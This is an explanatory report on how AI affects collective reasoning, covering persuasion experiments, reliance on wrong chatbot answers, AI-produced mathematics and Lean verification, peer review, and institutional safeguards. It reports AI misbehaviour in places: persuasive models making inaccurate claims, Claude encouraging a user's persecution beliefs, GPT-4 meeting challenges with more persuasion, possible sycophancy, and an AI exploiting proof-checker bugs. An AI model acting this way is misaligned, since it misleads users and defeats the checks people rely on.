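The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive power after controlling for the total number of claims. A developer who trains a model to persuade may therefore get more falsehoods without wanting them.

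### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. The models moved political opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for pay and competed for cash prizes. Eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

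The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can deliver. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants rarely noticed when a persuader was misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so they had little reason to check them.

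### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on political opinions fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI raised 14.7 pence more for charity from each £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. That difference had disappeared when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

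The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so selective drop-out is unlikely to explain the results. The remaining 1.9 points came from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The study does not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters for anyone who consults a chatbot every day.

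Some other effects have faded less, though they were measured over shorter periods. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a conversation with an AI made participants moderately more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The gain had not shrunk after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements in the intended direction, and that the shift remained two weeks later. But this study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance after the removal of two outliers.

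*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, followed people for longer. Patients could use a chatbot that stopped working immediately after they saw a doctor. The doctors' general practice showed no lasting change, but the chatbot still affected medical testing when the same patients returned three to six months later. A single exposure may have changed what the patients asked their doctors for. The patients may also have kept consulting other AI tools, which would have renewed the influence.

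### The case that the effects are small

Sceptics can point to *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, in which AI messages shifted attitudes by only 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly worked better than a single generic message. In the much larger 2025 experiments, tailoring also added little, but conversation was more persuasive.

A stronger objection is that participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Outside a study, few people may choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. Rival campaigns could also use the same models and partly cancel each other out. But a modest average effect can hide large individual changes. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to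 an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

People also discount advisers they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They then had GPT-4.1 argue against the misconception in a chat. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's head with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28 percent, so most of the effect remained. Participants who saw this version wrote and argued more.

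The chatbot was defending the view most economists hold, so by making participants distrust it, the warning helped them keep their misconceptions. Distrust based on party can lead people to reject good advice as easily as bad, and it depends on people knowing where a message came from. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI. Earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

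### Chatbot influence compared with organized deliberation

Large and lasting influence need not be harmful, since people also change their minds when they learn something. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) seeks to distinguish harmful influence from harmless influence by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. The organizers record participants' opinions before and after.

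Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Most participants discussed a group of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while a control group talked to a chatbot about travel. The models acted as discussion partners, without instructions to persuade. About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

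For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the earlier poll. The two changes tended to go in the same direction on American political questions (*p* = 0.02) and on questions about AI chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The control group didn't show this pattern, so discussing the issue itself seems to have produced the pattern. The six models had very similar effects.

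This counts against the assumption that AI influence corrupts by default. If chatbots mainly misled people, we would have no particular reason to expect their users' opinions to move as informed citizens' opinions do. Like Longino's norms, the comparison is a way to judge a process without assuming which opinions are correct.

The result does not show that people reasoned as they would have in a deliberative poll, because a shallow summary of the experts' views could have moved average opinion the same way. The researchers also did not test whether participants got better or worse at finding errors, or whether the changes lasted. Deliberative polls are not neutral either, because somebody has to choose the briefing material.

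Deliberation in the earlier polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbots left it essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. The similarity between the models also has a drawback, because if all six shared a mistake, users could not discover it by switching from one to another.

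### Accepting wrong answers

In persuasion experiments, an AI argues for a position, but people may also adopt an AI's answers without any argument. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly.

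In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. According to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2 percent of the time across the three experiments and overruled them 19.7 percent of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted 93 percent of correct answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, apparently in a single experiment, which suggests they could hardly tell the two apart.

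Many participants did not check the chatbot's answers, although they could have done so with a little arithmetic. Trusting a source that is usually right can be sensible, and today's chatbots normally solve such puzzles easily, but the experimenters had made this one fail on purpose. Shaw described the experiments to PsyPost as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

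Some of the harm was reversible. When the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done, they rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. The feedback let them check the advice independently, which is rarely possible with political and moral questions. Payment without feedback may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people admitted ignorance less often when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. This could harm a community as well as the individual, because people are more likely to investigate a question they know is open.

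*GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025) suggests that asking a chatbot to defend its answer is a poor substitute for checking the answer elsewhere. Randazzo and colleagues studied how 72 management consultants checked GPT-4's work on a business problem. When the consultants questioned its output or pointed out errors, the model often responded with more persuasion. The study examined records of these conversations and did not randomly assign anyone to challenge the model, so it cannot show how often a challenge led to a worse decision. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

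### What happens when the AI is taken away

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI. The worry is that people will lose the ability to do the task themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's performance while they had it. Once it was removed, they did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had it. About ten minutes of help was enough to cause this.

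These trials show that the AI help caused the drop, but not that people had permanently lost a skill. Someone who has just watched an AI solve a problem may be less willing to work through the next one. Researchers would need to test the same people again after weeks without AI to distinguish lost motivation from lost ability.

The evidence for long-term decline comes mostly from surveys. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, caution that a much-cited study linking AI use to weaker critical thinking surveyed people only once. Heavy use may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. AI help can reduce unaided performance in the short run, but it is unclear how much ability people really lose and how quickly it returns.

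### Signs of distortion in everyday conversations

Experiments cannot show how often such problems arise in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated methods to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to distorted beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. In some severe cases, Claude encouraged a user's belief that they were being persecuted.

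Even at a low rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 severe cases daily. Potentially distorting conversations became more common over the period studied, and users rated them more favourably than other conversations. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect the problem, and developers who train models on them may make it worse.

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm. A transcript shows what Claude told someone, but seldom what that person went on to believe or whether a friend later talked them out of it. The study also cannot establish why the rate rose. The cause could be changes in the models, in who was using them, or in what users felt comfortable discussing.

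### How these effects may reinforce one another

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a review with 30 authors, identify three ways AI could damage collective reasoning: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. They present evidence for each separately, but argue more tentatively that the three "likely amplify one another". They report that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike, and say that a split into separate camps may follow.

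The three could combine if a person lets a chatbot do most of their thinking about a subject, learns less about it, and has fewer objections ready when an AI argues for a false claim. If they accept the claim and repeat it online, it may enter the next model's training data and start the feedback loop that the lock-in model describes.

Some evidence supports the step from offloading to persuasion. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But the less informed people had not necessarily become so by using AI. To test the step properly, researchers would have to assign some people to rely on AI for months and then measure how easily it persuaded them. The step from changed opinions to retrained models is even harder to observe, because outsiders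 seldom know what developers train their models on.

Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve collective reasoning, though not by default. *DeliberationBench* gives this hope some support.

The most serious case would be a belief that a person takes from an AI, acts on and keeps using in later reasoning. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this "belief offloading" and note that the person may still feel they reached the belief independently. They define the term but present no data. The political persuasion experiments measured opinions over several months but not whether people acted on them. The charity experiment measured action and found no lasting effect.

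## Mathematics and peer review under AI

The experiments on persuasion and reliance tested individuals, but by 2026 AI was also changing how research communities find their errors. It changed mathematics most. Mathematicians can now use software to verify a proof in days, when the same work once took years. They also have far more results than they can read. Most other fields face the same surge of papers without an equally strong way to check them.

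### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that mathematicians who advised the company called the manuscripts "the beginning, not the completion".

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, the Chinese business site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

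One day is fast compared with other fields. Science Chronicle (2025) gives the median time to retraction for COVID-19 research as 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal papers. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a May 2025 paper that other authors cited hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it. But a quick withdrawal shows that somebody found those errors, without showing how many remain. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with computer-checkable code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, and checking more than half of the collection still depends on human readers.

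Some mathematicians resented getting this work. A group whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association said nobody had asked for it, called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The company answered that it welcomed scrutiny and would correct or withdraw papers when people found errors.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics, in a language that software can check. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use Lean, a program that accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem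 Prover*, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Ordinary mathematicians can now check their own papers this way with a subscription to a leading AI model (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026).

Lean is about as independent a test as any community has had, because an author's reputation or funding has no effect on whether it accepts a proof step. Lysenko's supporters, by contrast, could report a good harvest that had not happened. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

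Formalizing a proof can also expose errors that experts have missed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its first proof, which runs to thousands of journal pages. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems the classification depends on, and proved that theorem another way.

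What Lean guarantees is that the proof establishes the statement written in the code, which may not be the statement the author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and states that when *n* is at least 3,

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

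Someone might state this in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as meaningful but reject every proof of it, so the author would soon notice. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally contains contradictory conditions, nothing satisfies it, and Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all objects that satisfy it.

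According to the post, 290 OpenAI theorems come with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily be misled.

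Checking the statement can itself be a large job. To confirm that the formal classification of finite simple groups means what it should, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have broken it somewhere. This is good evidence, but less independent than a reading by someone outside the project.

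Someone also has to run the test, and not everyone has a powerful enough computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could check them only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has also had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof, and an AI system searching hard for any proof Lean will accept might find another. Buzzard has no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail these tests, but as of mid-November people had not run them systematically.

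### Correct proofs that few people understand

A proof can pass every check and still teach mathematicians little. When OpenAI announced in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, the Lean code left little doubt that the result was right, but the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) find most of the October write-ups impenetrable too. They also describe a team that was formalizing a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company's AI finished first. The team threw away the AI's code because cleaning it up was more trouble than writing it again.

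Avigad and colleagues support using AI to formalize mathematics, but they warn that a badly run effort could set the field back decades and be hard or impossible to recover from. This is a forecast by seven experts, and nobody has measured such damage. Still, they argue plausibly that recovery would be hard because few people would get credit for building a good library if a huge library of poor code already existed.

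A checker also cannot establish whether a problem was worth solving. This was the main complaint of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in a September declaration that appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as a proxy for understanding. In their view, a solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies using famous problems as benchmarks will break the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians.

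The declaration gathered over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, explained his refusal to sign in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding have always changed, and that no one person could fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups even though people wrote all of it.

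Nguyen is right about the classification, but each of its hundred or so authors understood a part and could answer questions about it. An AI-written proof may at first have nobody who can do this, though people can still supply the missing understanding. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which other mathematicians have since built on. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, 2026) describes mathematicians writing explanations to accompany an AI's formal proofs. So the chain need not break, but somebody has to want to do this work. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving compelling new explanations the kind of academic credit traditionally given to new proofs.

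The larger risk is to training. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a doctoral student interviewed for the piece worries that beginners will ask an AI for one answer to an exercise when they should be struggling to find several. If they do, mathematicians could become less capable even as the number of theorems grows, which the knowledge-collapse model allows. This too is an argument, and the effect will take years to measure.

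### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians had already complained about attribution. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted the mathematician Fournier-Facio, who wanted OpenAI "held to the same academic standards that we are". OpenAI said it was meeting those standards.

The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. In the Korean report, the social scientist Park Han-woo reads it as a warning against letting AI's answers replace human judgement and responsibility.

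The rule on credit matters for correction because universities hire people based on their papers. A hard theorem used to be good evidence that its author was a good mathematician. If anyone can get one from an AI, hiring committees will find it harder to tell strong candidates from weak ones, and the people they choose will judge the next candidates. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a field that judges candidates less accurately is also more likely to keep a false theory. Mathematics has some protection, more than other fields, because Lean will reject a false proof regardless of who holds the senior posts.

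### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules to try to address these problems. It explains the changes by pointing out that authors can now use AI to make progress on an important problem without understanding it. The 99-member program committee debated the rules and voted to adopt them as an experiment. The last column of the table below gives a likely drawback of each rule.

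| Rule | Weakness it addresses | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | More papers than the committee can properly discuss | No limit on the number of authors |
| Reviewers see the authors' names | Authors who would not stand behind their work; conflicts of interest among reviewers | Reviewers may favour people they know |
| All submissions are public | Unfinished drafts; confidentiality rules that stop reviewers from using AI | Rejections become easy to infer |
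| An author explains the work in a video | Authors who do not understand their own papers | Good researchers who speak badly may suffer |
| Everyone may use AI but must disclose it | Hidden use | Relies on honesty |

The video is the most original of these rules. According to STOC's instructions, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author on screen. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video tests whether at least one person understands the result, which Lean cannot do. It is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse with an AI's help and reviewers cannot interrupt a recording with questions.

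Showing authors' names is a harder trade-off because it makes people answerable for their papers but also allows more homophily. Anonymous review was one way to uphold Merton's universalism.

The only early result is the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. By November, STOC's public list had reached 1,665. The cap did not keep submissions within the forecast, though there might have been more without it, and some may since have dropped out for lack of a video. Nobody can yet tell whether the accepted papers will be better, because STOC's call for papers schedules decisions for 1 February 2027. FOCS, another major conference in the field, is surveying its community about changes, and the survey runs until January (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*, 2026).

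### Peer review without a proof checker

Submissions have grown even faster in machine learning, where no program can confirm that a paper's conclusion is right. The STOC committee reports that submissions to the ICLR conference rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Reviewers there must judge experiments they mostly can't repeat.

Many reviewers have turned to AI. Pangram, a company that sells detection software, estimated in November 2025 that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Detectors make mistakes, and the company profits from concern about the problem, but even half that figure would mean thousands of reviews. Such reviews may contain good criticism, but they are probably less independent of one another, because reviewers who consult the same model are likely to miss the same faults.

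AI can also improve human reviews. In a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system sent some reviewers comments on their drafts, pointing out vague or mistaken criticisms. About 27 percent of those who received comments revised their reviews, and readers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The trial did not establish whether reviewers caught more errors.

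Invented references are the easiest fault to measure. In January 2026 GPTZero, another detection company, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 of the 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. That is only about 1 percent of the papers, but all of them had passed peer review. Software can catch invented references by looking each one up. Checking automatically whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it is much harder, and a retracted paper passes the lookup because it was a real publication.

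Conferences without a proof checker have mostly responded by limiting submissions or requiring disclosure. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows at most 25 submissions per author. For 2027, it also limits each person to one paper on which no author has the publication record to qualify as a reviewer. This second limit protects the supply of reviewers, but it restricts newcomers far more than established researchers. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has dropped its ban on AI-written text and now requires authors to disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026).

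### Can repetition manufacture a consensus?

Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, argues in the essay *When Errors Become Consensus* that errors can become accepted through repetition. Hu uses "synthetic consensus" for a claim that seems credible mainly because papers, textbooks, databases and AI systems keep repeating it. Each repetition looks like support, although nobody has tested the claim again. This resembles the double counting in the lock-in model, but it happens across the whole scientific literature.

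Parts of this account rest on measurements. Hu cites a study of citations to a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, which its journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 publications had cited the trial favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Hu also cites evidence that paper mills, businesses that sell fake research articles, have grown exponentially over the past decade.

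There is some evidence that chatbots pass such errors on. In a test described in an AI Incident Database article, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The test was small and the model is now old, so newer systems that search the web may do better or worse.

None of this evidence shows the last step in Hu's argument, in which AI makes a false claim look better supported each time it repeats it. The omega-3 trial kept its reputation until 2019 without chatbots, so it shows that human authors fail to pass on corrections. Experiments on model collapse measure a different fault, the loss of rare material. Researchers could test Hu's claim directly by planting a weakly supported statement, passing it through several rounds of AI summaries and recording whether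 the wording becomes more certain. For now the claim is a reasonable hypothesis, and Hu is open about helping to run two of the initiatives the essay recommends.

### Narrower questions

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could produce scientific "monocultures". They explain in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that researchers may drift towards questions that AI tools handle well and mistake those for all the questions worth asking. If AI also replaces some researchers, there will be less variety in how those looking for false assumptions think.

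The best measurement so far supports the first part of this warning. In *Nature* in January 2026, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analyzed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and follow-on papers engaged with one another 22 percent less. They suggest that AI draws scientists to subjects that already have plenty of data. Most of the papers predate chatbots and used earlier kinds of machine learning. Ambitious scientists may also have been more likely both to adopt AI and to choose popular topics.

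Health research offers a more extreme example. Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used a large public survey of Americans' health to link a single factor to a single disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many of these papers do not correct for chance findings, the problem behind psychology's replication crisis. Suchak and colleagues suspected AI tools and paper mills but could not show how many of the papers came from either. One member of the team, commenting on Hu's essay, wrote that such AI-supported work was starting to crowd out novel research.

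## Which features to preserve so that AI influence stays correctable

Health researchers, courts and voters have nothing like the proof checkers of mathematics, so they depend more on the other conditions that helped communities recover in the past. AI could weaken or strengthen all of these conditions. Preserving them takes time and money every year, including years when they reveal no problems.

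### Independent tests

Developers often grade a model's answers with other models because human graders are slow and expensive. This works badly if the graders make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, removing a single group of AI judges with similar errors corrected 150 of 319 wrong majority verdicts. This shows that a large majority may contain few independent opinions. The analysis covered only verdicts already known to be wrong, so it does not show how to fix a panel in advance.

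Forecasts are a better test because events settle them. A government could require an AI adviser to record predictions before the outcome, and have someone independent of the supplier score them. The events must happen after the model's training ended. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models 568 questions that events had already settled, and flagged 27 percent of the questions as likely to have leaked into the training data. AI makes such tests easier to run because it can draft and score thousands of questions. The main drawback is the wait, since a forecast about pensions in 2050 can't be scored this decade.

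### Outside communities and rival models

If every country consults the same model, no outside community is free of its errors. Buying from several suppliers is the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Spiro found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If *n* equally accurate advisers have errors with correlation *r*, together they are worth

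*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was the same for all three models, so even independent forecasters would all be wrong together when something unlikely happened. The models are also two years old. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem by counting how often models gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so models may become worse checks on each other as they improve.

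Buyers could choose models by behaviour instead of brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to measure how much the answers of 38 models shared patterns of wording. They compared this with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared error was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. The relationship is modest, so it can guide a choice but cannot guarantee that two models' errors will be independent. Using a second model also requires a second contract, and the most independent one available may be less accurate.

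AI can bring outside communities closer as well, because people can now read foreign criticism in translation within seconds.

### Groups that deliberate without AI

A group that keeps working without AI would be a refuge from its influence. *the ai bargain* (2026), an essay on keeping moral reasoning alive, calls for more face-to-face forums in addition to classrooms, juries and community meetings. Groups working without AI would keep their skills in use, and other people could compare their conclusions with those of groups that use AI. Deliberative polls already provide this kind of comparison for chatbots, and Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* calls it concerning if chatbots and deliberative polls move opinions in opposite directions.

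A ministry could assign a random tenth of its suitable cases to panels that decide them without AI, and publish how their decisions differ from those made with AI. Without random assignment, the panels might get easier cases. The panels could still use AI for translation and clerical work, which would reduce their cost.

These panels would be slower and might decide some cases worse. They would also be hard to isolate, since members who use chatbots at home would bring in what they had learned. If a panel agreed with the AI, it might have reached the same view independently or absorbed it from chatbots. Comparing recent decisions with those from before the AI was introduced could help show whether both groups had drifted.

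### People who can do the work unaided

Measuring how well people perform with AI does not show whether they could still manage without it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes comparing people's decisions before and after they see AI advice, in cases where the advice is wrong. Suppose one doctor is right in 90 percent of such cases before seeing the advice and 60 percent after, while another is right in 60 percent both times. Both end with the same score, but the first doctor needs to learn when to reject the AI's advice, while the second needs to learn more medicine.

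A hospital could run this test every year on old cases with known outcomes. It would take staff time, and doctors who expected some of the advice to be wrong would probably be more careful than usual, so the results would look too good.

AI could also help train people, for example by asking for a student's view before offering its own. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends "philosophical corrigibility", the habit of being clear about what would make one revise a belief. Writing this down before consulting a chatbot takes almost no effort, though a persuasive reply might still lead people to abandon what they wrote.

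### Intact records

AI is already weakening one important archive indirectly. Major news publishers, including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*, have started blocking the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, because they fear that AI companies will take training data from it. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that local news outlets are doing the same. Mark Graham replied to the publishers in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026).

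Text from before 2022, when generative AI became widely available, is especially useful because it is almost certainly free of AI writing. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* compares it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, but warns that people can easily change a file's date stamp. Libraries could publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text, and keep copies in several countries, though publishers would lose some control over their articles. The *Pre-1900 Corpus*, English texts collected to train the model GPT-1900, lists the year, title and source of every document. AI makes archives like this easier to transcribe and search, but old texts preserve the errors and prejudices of their time.

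Readers also need to know where a claim came from, since ten articles that repeat one AI summary amount to one source. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose signed provenance records showing who made a piece of content, with which tools and on whose authority. They concede that these records don't show whether the content is true. If major companies refused to take part, people could use a missing record to discredit genuine material.

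Changes to a model need to be recorded too. Marchal and colleagues suggest publicly logging significant updates, but give no working example. A useful entry would state who ordered the change and why, and show how the model answered a fixed set of questions before and after it. A public log would require suppliers to reveal some commercial secrets, and people trying to misuse the model could read it too.

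### Appointments that no single party controls

When a government buys a model, it also gets the developer's decisions about which requests to refuse and which views to treat as reasonable. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that this can shift authority from elected officials to the people who write the model's rules, even if the model works as intended. AI could also affect who gets hired to check it. If many employers screened applicants with models that made similar errors, they could all wrongly reject the same people.

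To spread control, different bodies could choose the model, write the tests it must pass and appoint the people who use it. Contracts could require that a government be able to change suppliers without rebuilding its systems. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, already give some governments an alternative. Citizens could also help write the model's rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which models based on rules drafted by representative groups of the public were about as safe as the developers' own and less biased. These measures would add contracts and slow down decisions, and somebody would still have to settle disagreements about whose values to use.

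### Safety for dissenters

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that AI surveillance lets states suppress dissent more precisely and at lower cost. A workplace chatbot could have a similar effect if managers could read what employees asked it. But a private conversation with an AI can help a nervous critic work out an objection before risking it in public.

Institutions could accept objections under pseudonyms, vote by secret ballot and forbid managers and suppliers to read members' conversations with an AI. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe online platforms that check people's identities but let them take part under pseudonyms. The identity checks make it harder for someone to flood a discussion with invented participants.

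Such privacy makes misconduct harder to investigate. It also conflicts with complete provenance records, which expose dissenters by showing who wrote what. Digital credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing who they are could ease the conflict, but only if everyone can get them.

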